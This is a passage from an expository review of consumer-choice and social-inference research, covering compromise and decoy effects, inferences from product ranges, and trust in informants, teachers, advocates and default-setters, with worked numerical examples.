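Suppose a tourist at an American cinema wants a soft drink. He knows that he drinks about as much as most people, but the sizes are in fluid ounces, a unit he doesn't know. If the cinema sells 16-ounce and 24-ounce drinks, he has no reason to prefer either. If it also sells a 32-ounce drink, he takes the 24, because a cinema probably stocks sizes that suit its customers and the middle size should suit an average one. If the third size were 12 ounces instead, he would take the 16.

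Now suppose 100 such tourists visit the cinema. Twenty think they drink less than most people, 60 think they are average, and 20 think they drink more. From the two-size menu, the light drinkers buy 16 ounces, the heavy drinkers buy 24, and the average drinkers split evenly, so the cinema sells 50 of each. When it adds the 32-ounce size, it sells 20 of the 16-ounce drinks, 60 of the 24-ounce and 20 of the 32-ounce. Among people who buy one of the original two sizes, the share who buy the larger one rises from 50% to 75%.

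This result depends on how many people consider themselves average. If the tourists divided equally into light, average and heavy drinkers, a third would buy each size. The 16 and 24 would still sell equally well, so there would be no overall compromise effect even though some individuals had switched.

Sharpe, Staelin and Huber (2008), in *Using Extremeness Aversion to Fight Obesity*, found a similar pattern in three studies of soft drinks. People consumed more when the smallest size was removed or a larger one was added. The researchers attributed this to a dislike of extremes and insensitivity to price, and concluded that a firm does best to drop its smaller sizes and add a larger one. Wernerfelt's rule predicts the same shift. But in each study the same people chose from several sets, so they could see that the range varied and had less reason to treat any one range as a guide to what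 most people drink.

The same reasoning extends to the attraction effect. Suppose a shopper with average tastes is choosing between a basic kettle and a premium one. The shop then adds a third kettle that costs as much as the premium one but is slightly worse. If the shop's selection is representative of the market, most kettles are near the expensive end, so an average buyer probably belongs there too. The premium kettle is the better of the two at that end, so the shopper buys it.

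### Measuring the inference

Zettelmeyer, Prelec and Wernerfelt (1997), in *The Role of Inference in Context Effects*, tried to measure how much of these effects such reasoning could explain. According to McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018), in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, participants first compared their own tastes with other consumers' in several product categories. They then saw two products from some categories and three from others, and estimated how good each product was relative to everything of its kind on the market. They made their choices a week later.

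The researchers used each person's tastes and estimates to predict how much the third product would change choices if people simply matched their place among consumers to a product's place in the market. The predicted effect was two-thirds as large as the average actual effect. The predictions also accounted for about half of the variation between product categories, so inference helped to explain why the effect was larger in some categories than in others.

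These figures are the best evidence for inferences about the market, but they don't prove that the estimates caused the choices. A kettle may look better beside a worse one. Someone who saw it that way would rate the kettle higher and be more likely to buy it, without concluding anything about the market. Even if the estimates did cause the choices, a third of the average effect would need another explanation.

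### What buyers can learn from a product line

Wernerfelt's buyer assumes that the range on sale reflects the market. But a shop chooses its range to make money, so a sensible buyer might ask whether the range is misleading. Kamenica's *Contextual Inference in Markets* (2008) analyses this as an equilibrium. The firm chooses its products knowing what customers will conclude from them, customers draw their conclusions knowing how the firm chooses, and neither could do better by changing its behaviour alone.

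In an invented example, an outdoor shop sells a basic boot and a better, more waterproof one. The shop and 60 of its 100 customers, who live nearby, know whether the local trails are wet. The other 40 customers are visitors who don't know. Stocking an expedition boot as well would cost the shop $600.

If the trails are wet, the locals buy the expedition boot instead of the better boot, which earns the shop an extra $8 per customer, or $480 in total. That doesn't cover the $600. But visitors who see the expedition boot conclude that the trails are wet, and they buy the better boot instead of the basic one. This earns the shop another $10 per visitor, or $400 in total, so stocking the expedition boot leaves it $280 ahead.

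If the trails are dry, the locals buy the basic boot whatever else is on the shelf. Misleading the visitors would earn the shop $400 but cost it $600, so it stocks the expedition boot only when the trails are wet. Visitors who see the expedition boot can therefore correctly infer that the trails are wet, and they switch to the middle boot, although none of them buys the expedition boot itself.

In this example, the expedition boot loses money by itself but increases sales of another product. *Contextual Inference in Markets* calls such products premium loss leaders. The arrangement depends on the locals. If 80 of the 100 customers were visitors, misleading them when the trails were dry would earn $800, more than the cost of stocking the boot, so visitors could no longer treat the boot as proof that the trails were wet.

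Kamenica argues that choice overload, in which people become less willing to buy as the range grows, can also occur in equilibrium. For example, an ice-cream stall with room for three flavours will probably stock the most popular ones, so a visitor who doesn't know any of them is still likely to get one they like. A stall with thirty flavours also stocks some that few people like, so choosing without knowing the flavours is riskier there.

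The cinema customer only has to assume that the sizes on sale are representative, much like a learner who assumes strong sampling. The visitors in the boot shop also have to think about the shop's reasons, so they come closer to the intentional selection account. However, they use those reasons to learn about the trails, not about which features the shop wants them to consider.

Buyers can also learn from a product line that a feature is important. In *The Discriminating Consumer*, Bertini and Wathieu report three controlled experiments and one natural experiment on crowded product ranges. When there were many alternatives rather than few, people were willing to pay more for high-quality products and less for low-quality ones. Bertini and Wathieu propose that people take a crowded range as a sign that other consumers care about small differences in quality, and conclude that quality must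 matter. As in the print access example, people infer that a feature is relevant, but here they infer it from what other buyers seem to want rather than from what the presenter is trying to communicate.

### Options as information

People can also use a menu to learn what counts as a high or low value. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie tested this in 2014 with a hiring problem adapted from Christopher Hsee. Two people apply for a job that requires a made-up programming language called YT. Candidate A has a grade average of 3.8 and has written 10 YT programs, while Candidate B has an average of 3.1 and has written 70.

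Participants who saw only one candidate gave A the higher salary, while those who saw both gave B the higher salary. A common explanation is that people give more weight to an unfamiliar attribute when they can compare two values. But someone who sees only Candidate B doesn't know whether 70 programs is a lot, while someone who sees both candidates at least knows that another applicant has written far fewer.

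Sher and McKenzie asked participants to estimate low, average and high levels of YT experience among the applicants. The estimates differed greatly depending on which candidates people had seen. The researchers then gave each set of estimates as background information to a new participant, who evaluated only one candidate. These new participants reproduced the original pattern of salaries. The inferences people drew from the candidates therefore had the same effect as the candidates themselves, as McKenzie and colleagues argue.

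This design is stronger than asking people to rate a product and then choose it, because different people made the estimates and the decisions. It shows that the inferences are enough to produce the pattern. But the original participants may have reached their salaries another way, such as by comparing 70 directly with 10.

A related experiment by Johannes Müller-Trede and colleagues (2015) produced choices that look even less rational. They invented three attributes of sound systems, so participants had no prior knowledge of what the numbers meant:

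| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic range | 10 | 26 | 16 |
| Sound depth | 17 | 12 | 29 |
| Acoustic power | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

Option A is better than option B on two attributes, B is better than C on two, and C is better than A on two. A buyer who considers the attributes about equally important, and who learns what counts as good only from the two options on display, can reasonably choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

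The researchers used a test that allows a person's preferences to vary over time, as long as they don't depend on which pair is on display. Writing P(A,B) for the probability of choosing A over B, such a person must satisfy

P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) ≤ 1

A buyer who always follows the cycle has a total of 1 + 1 − 0 = 2. One-third of participants violated such conditions to a statistically significant extent, and more than half did so in a second task where some attribute values were missing.

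The model correctly predicted where these cycles would occur, but another explanation is possible. A buyer who just picks the system that is better on more attributes, and draws no conclusions about sound systems in general, would make the same choices in the first task.

### Comparing the options directly

Other theories leave out inference. In some of these, the chooser evaluates each option by its advantages and disadvantages relative to the others. Loss aversion, the tendency to give more weight to losses than to gains of the same size, then favours compromise options.

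Suppose a basic camera scores 1 for quality and 3 for cheapness, a middle camera scores 2 for both, and a top camera scores 3 for quality and 1 for cheapness. Each point of advantage over another camera adds 1 to a camera's value, and each point of disadvantage subtracts 2. If the shop sells only the basic and middle cameras, each has one point of advantage and one of disadvantage, so both have a value of −1. Adding the top camera lowers the middle camera's value by 1 (1 − 2) and the basic camera's by 2 (2 − 4). The middle camera is now worth more than the basic one, at −2 compared with −3.

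The same arithmetic can produce an attraction effect. Suppose the third camera is a decoy with a quality of 1.5 and a cheapness of 2. Compared with the decoy, the middle camera gains 0.5 because it is better in quality and equally cheap, while the basic camera gains 1 for being cheaper and loses 1 for being worse. The middle camera therefore scores −0.5 and the basic camera −1, so the chooser prefers the middle camera despite having learned nothing from the decoy.

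Attention can also change how much each attribute counts. The print-only plan may draw people's eyes to the word "print", so they give print access more weight. The effect resembles that of the inference about feature relevance, but here people weigh print more because it is harder to overlook, without concluding that it is relevant.

A third group of models describes how a preference develops over the seconds before a choice. In *The Effect of Preference Learning on Context Effects in Multi-alternative, Multi-attribute Choice*, Liu and Trueblood summarise several of them. In multialternative decision field theory, which Robert Roe and colleagues published in 2001, attention moves back and forth between the attributes, and at each moment the chooser compares every option with the average of the others. The results accumulate until one option's total reaches a threshold, and the chooser picks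 that option. The other models mostly accumulate comparisons between pairs of options.

Even if a model fits people's choices well, they may not have made such comparisons. *Extending Compromise Effect Models* points out that models of the compromise effect can describe the pattern whatever process produces it, and gives the inferences described by Wernerfelt and his colleagues as an example of such a process.

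### Slime mould, rectangles and counting jobs

The attraction effects in animals and slime mould are better evidence for comparison, since slime mould can't reason about markets or presenters. Simple perceptual tasks provide similar evidence. Someone picking the largest of three rectangles can see everything they need on the screen, so the extra rectangle gives them no information about the other two. These findings show that an added option can change choices without inference, though inference may still matter to shoppers, who have much more to be unsure about.

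A more direct test is to give people experience with the options. If they use the menu to learn about unfamiliar options, its influence should fade as they get to know the options themselves. Liu and Trueblood tested this with paid online workers who chose between short counting jobs. For instance, a worker could count the circles among 12 objects four times, or among 16 objects three times. In one part of the experiment the workers only chose, and in another they also had to do the jobs they picked. The order of the parts varied between groups.

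The analysis of the first experiment included 159 people. Those who had not yet done the jobs they chose were roughly indifferent between the two main jobs, a longer, easier one and a shorter, harder one. Once they had to do the jobs they chose, only about a third chose the longer one. The preference for the shorter job remained when people went back to choosing without working, which suggests that they had learned something lasting about what they liked.

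The effects of the added jobs did not fade with experience, but they ran in the opposite direction from the usual ones. The table shows how often people in the groups that began by only choosing picked each main job when it was the middle option and when it was at the end of the range:

| | Longer, easier job: middle | Longer, easier job: end | Shorter, harder job: middle | Shorter, harder job: end |
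|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before doing the chosen jobs | 21% | 47% | 23% | 41% |
| While doing the chosen jobs | 16% | 32% | 21% | 56% |

Decoys produced a much weaker reversal, making people slightly less likely to choose the target. A second experiment, with 157 people, a different display and more forgiving scoring of the work, gave similar results. Liu and Trueblood concluded that people continue to evaluate options relative to one another even after learning their preferences.

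The reversed compromise effect may have a simpler explanation. Suppose half the workers always want the fewest tasks and half always want the fewest objects per task. Each group picks whichever job is at its favourite end of the range, so a job is chosen less often when it is in the middle, even though nobody's preference between the two main jobs has changed. Liu and Trueblood found that a model with unequal weights for the two attributes fit the choices well, which is consistent with this explanation. The result is therefore weaker evidence for direct comparison than it first seems, but it is still a problem for Wernerfelt's rule, because even inexperienced workers did not favour the middle job.

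Response times provide some support for the accumulation models. When the set included a decoy, people picked the competitor more often than the target in the fastest fifth of choices, but slower choices showed the usual attraction effect, with the target picked more often. The researchers did not control how long people took, so slower choosers may also have differed in other ways.

### How robust is the attraction effect?

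A theory of the attraction effect is useful only if the effect is common enough to need explaining. In their 2014 paper *The Limits of Attraction*, Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin cast doubt on how common it is. Their decoys did not produce the effect when the options weren't described in numbers. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn also reported failures to replicate the effect that year.

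Joel Huber, who helped discover the effect, and his colleagues replied to the critics. Liu and Trueblood cite their reply for the idea that people with firm preferences rely less on comparisons. If that is right, a decoy's failure to influence someone choosing a familiar snack isn't evidence against the effect in unfamiliar choices. But supporters of the effect then need to say beforehand which choices count as unfamiliar. Otherwise, they could dismiss any failure by calling the choice familiar.

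The limits Frederick and colleagues found could support either theory. A quality score of 70 means little without other scores, so people who see only numbers have a good reason to learn from the menu. Numbers also make it obvious that one option is worse than another, which would help someone who is only comparing the options.

Decoys certainly work in some settings. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice* cites evidence of decoy effects in markets ranging from diamonds to pork hindquarters. It also reports 22 new studies, several of which compare what people choose with the most they say they would pay. In three studies of the attraction effect, the share who preferred the target changed as follows when the researchers added a decoy:

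| | Preference from choice | Preference from willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants, first study | 33% to 63% | 2% to 6% |
| Apartments | 52% to 73% | 81% to 77% |
| Restaurants, second study | 30% to 52% | 91% to 92% |

The decoy significantly changed the preferences people showed when choosing in all three studies, but not the preferences they showed when stating how much they would pay. (In the apartment study, people rated how likely they were to choose each apartment instead of picking one.) The researchers propose that naming a price makes people think of what similar things cost elsewhere, so the other options on the menu influence them less. In further experiments, the difference between the two methods depended on whether the options' attributes predicted market prices well, as this explanation requires.

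The restaurant studies are less convincing than they look. Almost everyone would pay more for the restaurant with more stars, which was the competitor in the first study and the target in the second, so the decoy had little room to change people's answers. In the first study, the decoy roughly tripled the odds of preferring the target under both methods, but so few people would pay more for the target that the increase under the willingness-to-pay method could easily be chance.

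The apartments avoid most of this problem, but a compromise effect could have contributed alongside any attraction effect. The competitor was 475 square feet and a 5-minute walk from work, the target was 650 square feet and 15 minutes away, and the decoy was 700 square feet and 35 minutes away. Adding the decoy made the target the middle option in both size and distance.

If people do draw on outside prices, that fits well with the idea that they make inferences about the market, since someone who remembers what apartments cost has less to learn from three examples. It also fits direct comparison, because extra standards from memory could weaken the decoy's influence. The result is harder to reconcile with the intentional selection account, because someone who concludes from a menu that a short walk to work is important should be willing to pay more for one, as well as more likely to choose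 it.

### Three ways to tell the accounts apart

The theories make different predictions when the researcher changes what choosers know about the options or the presenter:

| Explanation | The options are random | The chooser already knows the goods | The presenter's goal changes but the set does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference about the presenter's goal | The effect disappears | The effect shrinks if the chooser also knows which features matter | Choices change |
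| Inference about the market | The effect remains if the options are a random sample of real products, and disappears if a computer invented them | The effect disappears | Choices stay the same if the set still represents the market |
| Direct comparison | The effect remains | The effect remains | Choices stay the same |

The first test depends on what "random" means. Three laptops drawn by lottery from everything on sale are good evidence about the market, perhaps better than three that a shop selected, but laptops with prices from a random number generator provide no evidence. The accidental print-only plan in the subscription experiments comes close to this test. It apparently didn't influence choices, which counts against a theory in which people compare whatever options are in front of them, unless they ignored that plan. This result can't separate the two kinds of inference, because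 people may have doubted the price.

Studies conflict on what happens when choosers know the goods. McKenzie and colleagues note that early work by Srinivasan Ratneshwar and colleagues (1987) indicated that familiarity with a product can affect the strength of the attraction effect, which suggested that inference had a role. *Compromising the compromise effect* reports two studies with real brand names, in which people preferred the extreme brands when the middle brand was relatively unfamiliar. Being in the middle evidently did not outweigh what people knew, or didn't know, about the brands. However, Liu and Trueblood's workers still responded to the added jobs after doing the work themselves, although not in the direction that either kind of inference would predict.

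The third test is the most direct test of the intentional selection account. Only the subscription experiments varied the presenter's reasons, and they did so without fully isolating them. Zettelmeyer and colleagues varied the products instead, Sher and McKenzie the candidates, and Liu and Trueblood the chooser's experience. Defaults provide related evidence, because people treat them as recommendations even though every option remains available.

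A cleaner version could use two newspapers that sell the same three plans at the same current prices. One wants to save its print edition, and the other wants to move its readers online but must sell print until a contract expires. A reader who only compares the plans, or uses them only to judge what subscriptions usually cost, should choose the same plan from both newspapers. A reader who cares what the newspaper was trying to communicate should be more interested in print from the first newspaper.

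## Presenters who are uninformed or have interests of their own

A newspaper that must sell print until a contract expires has a reason to offer it whether or not it suits readers. Other presenters mean well but are mistaken. An observer who assumes that every presenter is informed and helpful will sometimes be confidently wrong, like the people who thought a teacher had chosen three random lines. The observer can avoid this by also estimating the presenter's knowledge and motives from the same selections.

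### Judging the informant and the answer together

Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012), in *Epistemic trust*, modelled this problem for children learning words. An informant tells a child what an object is called, but the child can't see whether the informant knows the right word or wants to help. The model treats both as hidden variables, which the child has to infer along with the word itself:

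P(s, k, h | ℓ) ∝ P(ℓ | s, k, h) × P(s) × P(k) × P(h)

Here ℓ is the label the informant gives, s is the correct label, k is whether the informant is knowledgeable, and h is whether the informant is helpful. A knowledgeable informant believes the correct label, while an ignorant one believes a label picked at random. A helpful informant tends to give the label that will lead the child to share the informant's belief, as in the teacher's equation, and an unhelpful one tends to avoid that label.

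Suppose there are four possible labels. For simplicity, helpful informants always give the label they believe is correct, and unhelpful ones pick at random from the other three. The child starts out 60% sure that an informant is knowledgeable and, independently, 60% sure that the informant is helpful. The informant then names a ball, an object the child already has a word for.

| Informant | Before | After a correct label | After a wrong label |
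|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable and helpful | 36% | 78% | 0% |
| Knowledgeable but unhelpful | 24% | 0% | 44% |
| Ignorant but helpful | 24% | 13% | 33% |
| Ignorant and unhelpful | 16% | 9% | 22% |

A correct label makes the child more confident in the informant's knowledge and goodwill. A wrong label lowers the child's confidence in both, but the child can't tell whether the informant was lying or confused. If the informant's knowledge and motives stay the same, the next label has an 84% chance of being right after a correct one and a 14% chance after a wrong one. A random guess would be right 25% of the time, so after a wrong label the child should slightly prefer any of the other three words to the one this informant suggests.

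Shafto and colleagues compared the full model with four published experiments on four-year-olds. In one, the children preferred to learn from whichever informant had been more accurate. In another, they trusted their preschool teacher over a stranger until the teacher gave familiar objects the wrong names. In a third, they sided with a majority against a lone dissenter, which makes sense because uninformed people seldom agree by chance. Three people guessing independently among four labels would all agree only one time in 16.

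The fourth experiment, by Olivier Mascaro and Dan Sperber (2009), concerned motives. A puppet looked under two cups, one of which hid a sweet, and pointed to a cup. Before any warning, the children always looked where the puppet pointed. After an experimenter told them that the puppet was a "big liar", 77% of four-year-olds chose the other cup. They evidently realised that a liar who knows the answer can be useful. If the puppet is certain to lie, its pointing identifies the right cup as surely as an honest answer would when there are two cups, but would rule out only one cup if there were four.

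The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.82 with the four-year-olds' choices, and inferences about knowledge alone or motives alone could not explain all the results. The model fit best with children starting out 60% sure that an informant was knowledgeable and 60% sure that the informant was helpful. For the familiar teacher and the lying puppet, however, the researchers set these starting beliefs by hand to match what the children knew.

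Three-year-olds kept trusting the puppet after the warning. The model reproduces this if it assumes that they start out 90% sure that people are helpful and hold that belief more firmly. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers chose the extra firmness before fitting the 90%, so the fit partly reflects their hypothesis. They acknowledge that three-year-olds may not know what "liar" means. The model also leaves out subtler deceivers, such as one who tells the truth often enough to keep people listening.

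### Teachers who leave things out

Informants can also mislead people without saying anything false. Children who saw a teacher demonstrate one function of a toy tended to search less for others. If the toy has three more functions, the children are worse off for assuming the teacher had shown them everything.

Hyowon Gweon and colleagues (2014) found that six- and seven-year-olds rated a teacher who showed one function of a toy as less helpful when the toy had four functions than when it had only one. In *Didn't know, or didn't show?*, Bass, Bonawitz and Gweon report that children also explored a toy more after a demonstration if the teacher had previously left something out. In related work by Gweon and Mika Asaba, four-year-olds also gave lower ratings to teachers who left something out, but only if the children had first seen a teacher who showed everything.

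Leaving things out can be good teaching. When only three of a toy's 20 buttons worked, children preferred a teacher who pressed just those three, as long as the learner already expected most of the buttons to do nothing. Pressing the other 17 would have wasted the learner's time.

Whether an omission is a fault also depends on what the teacher knew. Bass, Hawthorne-Madell and colleagues, in *Not by number alone*, model this by turning the softmax rule into a test of the teacher:

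P(demonstrations | functions known, α) ∝ exp(α × U − C)

U is the total value of the demonstrated functions to the learner, and C is the teacher's cost of showing them. The consistency parameter α now represents the teacher's quality, since a teacher with a high α takes more account of the learner's benefit. The observer sees the demonstrations, knows which functions the teacher had discovered, and infers α by Bayes' rule.

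Suppose a teacher is equally likely to be careful (α = 2) or indifferent (α = 0). Each function is worth 1 to the learner and takes the teacher 1 unit of effort to show, and the teacher must show at least one. A teacher who knows two functions shows both with probability 0.58 if careful and 0.16 if indifferent. If this teacher shows only one, the observer's belief that the teacher is careful falls from 50% to 33%. If the teacher knew only one function, the belief stays at 50%, even though the learner received the same lesson.

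Bass and colleagues tested the model on 1,024 adults. Each saw a cartoon in which a man discovered some or all of a gadget's functions and then showed a woman how it worked. The gadget had two useful functions (telling the time and reporting the weather) and two trivial ones (saying hello and beeping). People rated the man's teaching higher when he showed more functions and more useful ones, and lower the more functions he knew. When he showed two functions, which two he showed affected his rating only if he knew about the others.

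The model accounted for 96% of the variation in average ratings across the 15 versions of the story, though the researchers had fitted two of its parameters to the same averages. People rated the man twice, with questions about his knowledge and intentions in between. When he had taught the only function he knew, his second rating was 0.77 points higher on the seven-point scale. When he had known all four and taught one, it was 0.12 points lower. Some people had apparently not taken full account of what he knew until they answered the questions.

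Preschoolers also make allowances for a teacher's ignorance. Bass, Bonawitz and Gweon had 34 children, mostly four and five years old, rate five teachers on a scale from 0 to 20. The children gave a higher rating to a teacher who knew one function and taught it than to one who knew four and taught the same one. They also gave higher ratings for showing more functions, but unlike adults they didn't care which ones. The ignorant teachers still scored lower than the one who knew and taught all four functions, but that comparison is weak evidence by itself because the researchers had introduced the fully informative teacher as an example of excellent teaching.

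### Weak evidence from an advocate

Advocates leave things out on purpose. A prosecutor wants a conviction and will present the evidence most likely to secure one. If that is a single witness with circumstantial evidence, a juror may think the defendant less likely to be guilty than before the witness spoke. Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect.

Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, explain the effect by what a juror expects of a prosecutor. A prosecutor with a stronger case would have presented it, so a weak case suggests that no stronger one exists. Barnett and colleagues call this selection of true evidence to persuade "rhetorical sampling", to distinguish it from weak, strong and pedagogical sampling.

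They tested the idea with a game called the Stick Contest. Two contestants can see five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long. A judge, who can't see the sticks, must decide whether their average length is more or less than 5 inches. One contestant wins if the judge says "longer" and the other if the judge says "shorter", and the judge knows this. Each contestant shows the judge one stick.

Suppose every length from 1 to 9 inches is equally likely, and the "longer" contestant shows a 6-inch stick. If the contestant picked it at random, the other four should average 5 inches, which makes the expected average of all five 5.2. But if the contestant showed the longest stick available, the other four lie between 1 and 6 inches and should average 3.5, so the expected average is only 4. The same calculation for other sticks gives:

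| Stick shown by the "longer" contestant | Expected average if picked at random | Expected average if it is the longest |
|---|---|---|
| 6 inches | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| 7 inches | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| 8 inches | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| 9 inches | 5.8 | 5.8 |

A judge who expects to be shown the longest stick should therefore count a 6- or 7-inch stick as evidence for "shorter". A 9-inch stick is equally strong evidence whether a partisan chose it or someone picked it blindfolded, because the other sticks could still be any possible length.

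Barnett and colleagues analysed data from 723 online participants. Before judging, the participants saw a sample set of sticks and predicted which ones each contestant would show. Two-thirds expected contestants to show their strongest evidence first. When these participants saw a barely favourable stick, such as a 6-inch one from the "longer" contestant, their belief in that contestant's side fell to 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral. Among the other third, who expected something weaker, belief stayed at 50.1.

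Theories that ignore the presenter can also predict a weak evidence effect. One of them holds that people count an argument against a claim whenever it falls short of some minimum strength. This theory fitted the judgements nearly as well as the model of a persuasive contestant. On a measure that penalises complexity, where lower is better, the persuasion model scored −16.4 and the minimum-strength model −13.3, each with a standard error of about 9. The link between what people expected and how they judged is better evidence for the persuasion model, because the minimum-strength model does not explain it.

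The link doesn't prove that the expectations caused the judgements. People who expected weak evidence may have been less attentive in general, and everyone had to think like a contestant before judging. Barnett and colleagues suggest training people on contestants with different habits, which would vary the expectations directly. They also point out that a clever advocate whose agenda is not public might hold back the strongest argument to appear neutral.

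### A default from a presenter with mixed motives

A prosecutor can present a strong or weak case, but many presenters have a more limited choice. Someone who sets a default, the option that takes effect unless the chooser picks another, can only mark one option. Suppose A and B are equally likely to be the better option for the chooser, and a presenter who knows which is better marks one as the default. A helpful presenter marks the better option, while a self-interested one, who earns a commission on B, always marks B. The chooser thinks the two types of presenter are equally likely.

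If B is better, both types mark B, so the chooser sees B marked with probability 1. If A is better, only the self-interested presenter marks B, so the chooser sees B marked with probability 1/2. After seeing B marked, the chooser should therefore assign a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/2), or 2/3, to B being better.

The same mark also lowers the chooser's belief that the presenter is helpful from 1/2 to 1/3, because a self-interested presenter always marks B and a helpful one does so only half the time. Advice can therefore be worth following even when it makes the adviser seem less helpful. If the presenter had marked A instead, the chooser would know that A is better and that the presenter is helpful, because only a helpful presenter marks A, and only when it is better.

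In general, if the chooser's prior probability of a helpful presenter is q, then after seeing B marked

P(B is better | B marked) = 1 / (2 − q)

P(presenter is helpful | B marked) = q / (2 − q)

| Prior belief that the presenter is helpful (q) | Belief that B is better | Belief that the presenter is helpful |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
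| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suspicion makes the chooser ignore the mark completely only when q is zero, because the chooser then knows that the presenter would have marked B whatever the facts. If there is any chance that the presenter is helpful, the mark is still some evidence, and in this example it is never evidence against B.

The mark would count against B only if B were more likely to be marked when it was the worse option. If the unhelpful presenter were a saboteur who always marked the worse option, the chooser's belief in B after seeing it marked would equal q. At q = 1/4 the belief would drop from 50% to 25%, and at q = 0 the chooser would be certain of A, like the four-year-olds with the lying puppet. The chooser therefore needs to know what a presenter's other interests are, not just that they exist. A salesperson on commission and a saboteur are equally unhelpful, but the chooser should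 ignore the salesperson's mark and choose the option the saboteur didn't mark.

A chooser often has some private evidence too. When q is 1/2, the mark is twice as likely if B is better as it is if A is better. Someone who was 60% sure of A should then give B a 57% chance and accept the default. Someone who was 75% sure of A should still give A a 60% chance and reject the default. The default changes the choice only of people who were less than two-thirds sure of A.

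### Defaults as messages

Employees are much more likely to join a pension plan when enrollment is the default than when they have to opt in. McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006) ran four experiments on retirement saving and organ donation, and concluded in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* that defaults work partly by revealing what policymakers think.

McKenzie and colleagues describe two of the experiments in their 2018 review. In one, participants read that policymakers had made either "organ donor" or "not an organ donor" the default. Those who read about the donor default were more likely to infer that the policymakers approved of donation and were donors themselves. In the other, participants stated their own views and then imagined setting the policy. Those willing to donate, or who thought others should, were much more likely to choose the donor default. The inference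 in the first experiment was therefore sensible, at least if policymakers choose defaults as these participants did.

Shoppers have more reason than citizens to doubt the motives of whoever sets a default. Christina Brown and Aradhna Krishna (2004), in *The Skeptical Shopper*, argued that a default can make consumers think about the seller's motives. *Incentives and Information as Driving Forces of Default Effects* (Altmann, Falk and Grunewald, 2015) summarises the idea as scepticism towards defaults set by profit-maximising firms. In two experiments, Brown and Krishna found that the size and even the direction of the default effect depended on whether people thought about the seller's motives and how they interpreted the default.

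Each view could be right about some presenters, and Altmann and colleagues tested this by varying the presenter's interests. An agent had to say whether a set of nine cards contained more red or black cards, and earned 50 points for a correct answer. A default setter received a hint that was right 80% of the time, then chose "more red" or "more black" as the default. The agent saw either two or five of the cards, then accepted the default or opted out at almost no cost. The 288 participants each played 50 rounds.

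In one version, default setters earned points when the agent was right. In another, they earned points whenever the agent said "red", regardless of the cards. In a third, half the setters had the first incentive and half had the second, and the agent didn't know which kind of setter had chosen the default.

| Default setter's interests | Defaults that matched the setter's hint | Defaults that agents accepted |
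|---|---|---|
| Aligned with the agent's | 98% | 90% |
| Half the setters aligned | 75% | 74% |
| Not aligned | 56% | 58% |

The half-aligned version is much like the example with options A and B, except that even a helpful setter is sometimes wrong. If selfish setters always choose red, a red default appears 90% of the time when red is correct and 60% of the time when black is. Seeing a red default should therefore raise belief in red only from 50% to 60%. A black default can come only from a helpful setter, so it should raise belief in black from 50% to 80%.

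In the last row, agents accepted 58% of defaults from setters who simply wanted them to say "red", but this is weak evidence of misplaced trust. Agents who ignored these defaults would still accept about half of them, because about half would match their own view. A better measure is how often agents accepted a default that contradicted their cards. When their cards were a weaker guide than the setter's hint, as with three black and two red, agents did this about 20% of the time with selfish setters and 40–50% of the time in the half-aligned version, where the theory predicted 20–30%.

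Some trust in selfish setters was reasonable, because their defaults matched their hints 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the defaults carried no information. Setters who scored higher on a questionnaire about honesty were more likely to choose black when their hint was black, although they could lose points by doing so. But agents whose own information was almost as good as the setter's would have earned more by ignoring defaults from selfish or possibly selfish setters. Agents who had no useful information of their own benefited from the defaults in every version. Agents who did badly on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were more likely to follow a selfish setter against their own evidence.

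The best-informed agents nearly always rejected a default that contradicted their cards, even when the setter shared their interests. This fits the two-thirds threshold in the simpler example, since a message from someone who knows less than the chooser shouldn't change the choice. The published version, *Communicating through Defaults* (Altmann, Falk and Grunewald, 2025), adds a second laboratory experiment and a representative survey. It again reports that acceptance of a default depends on both how closely the setter's and chooser's interests align and how well informed the chooser is.

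### Why warnings may not work

Learning about a presenter's interests may do less than expected to protect people who follow defaults because they trust the presenter. In 2005 Daylian Cain and colleagues found that people sometimes relied too heavily on selfish advisers even after learning of the conflict of interest. Steffel and Williams cite a 2015 study by George Loewenstein and colleagues in which telling people about a default, and what would happen if they did nothing, did not make the default less effective.

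The 2015 result may reflect sound reasoning. Someone who learns that a pension plan has a default learns nothing about why the employer chose it. A helpful or a selfish employer is as likely to have set this default as before, so the proper conclusion stays the same. A warning needs to change the chooser's view of how the presenter made the selection, for instance by revealing that the employer receives a fee from one of the funds.

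Defaults can also affect what people choose without conveying any information. People put off decisions, fail to notice that there is one to make, or dislike giving up what they already seem to have. Altmann and colleagues designed their card game to exclude these influences. Outside the laboratory, a chooser who completely distrusts the presenter could still end up with the default because they never got round to filling in the form.

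Expertise seems to be better protection, although the evidence is scattered. Åsa Löfgren and colleagues (2012) found that a default had no effect on whether environmental economists paid to offset their carbon emissions. Jeffrey Brown and colleagues (2011) found that employees who knew less about finance were more likely to stay in the default savings plan. Half of those who stayed gave complexity or a lack of information as a main reason. Both findings fit the idea that defaults act as messages, but the economists may also have been better than most people at making an active choice.

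### Taking options away

Presenters can also influence people by removing options. When an employer rules out the lowest levels of effort, the rule may reveal what the employer expects of the staff, even though it doesn't restrict anyone who already intended to work harder.

In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld (2006) tested how people respond when someone restricts their choices. An agent received 120 points and decided how many to give to a principal, who gained two points for each one given. Before the agent decided, the principal could require a small minimum or leave the agent free to choose any amount. Most agents gave less when the principal set a minimum. Most of those who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom.

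A rule can restrict someone's freedom whoever made it, so only distrust is an inference about the presenter. Falk and Kosfeld therefore also ran a version in which the experimenters imposed the minimum. Agents gave more under this minimum than when a principal had chosen the same one. They could give the same amounts in both cases, so they seem to have objected largely to the principal's decision.

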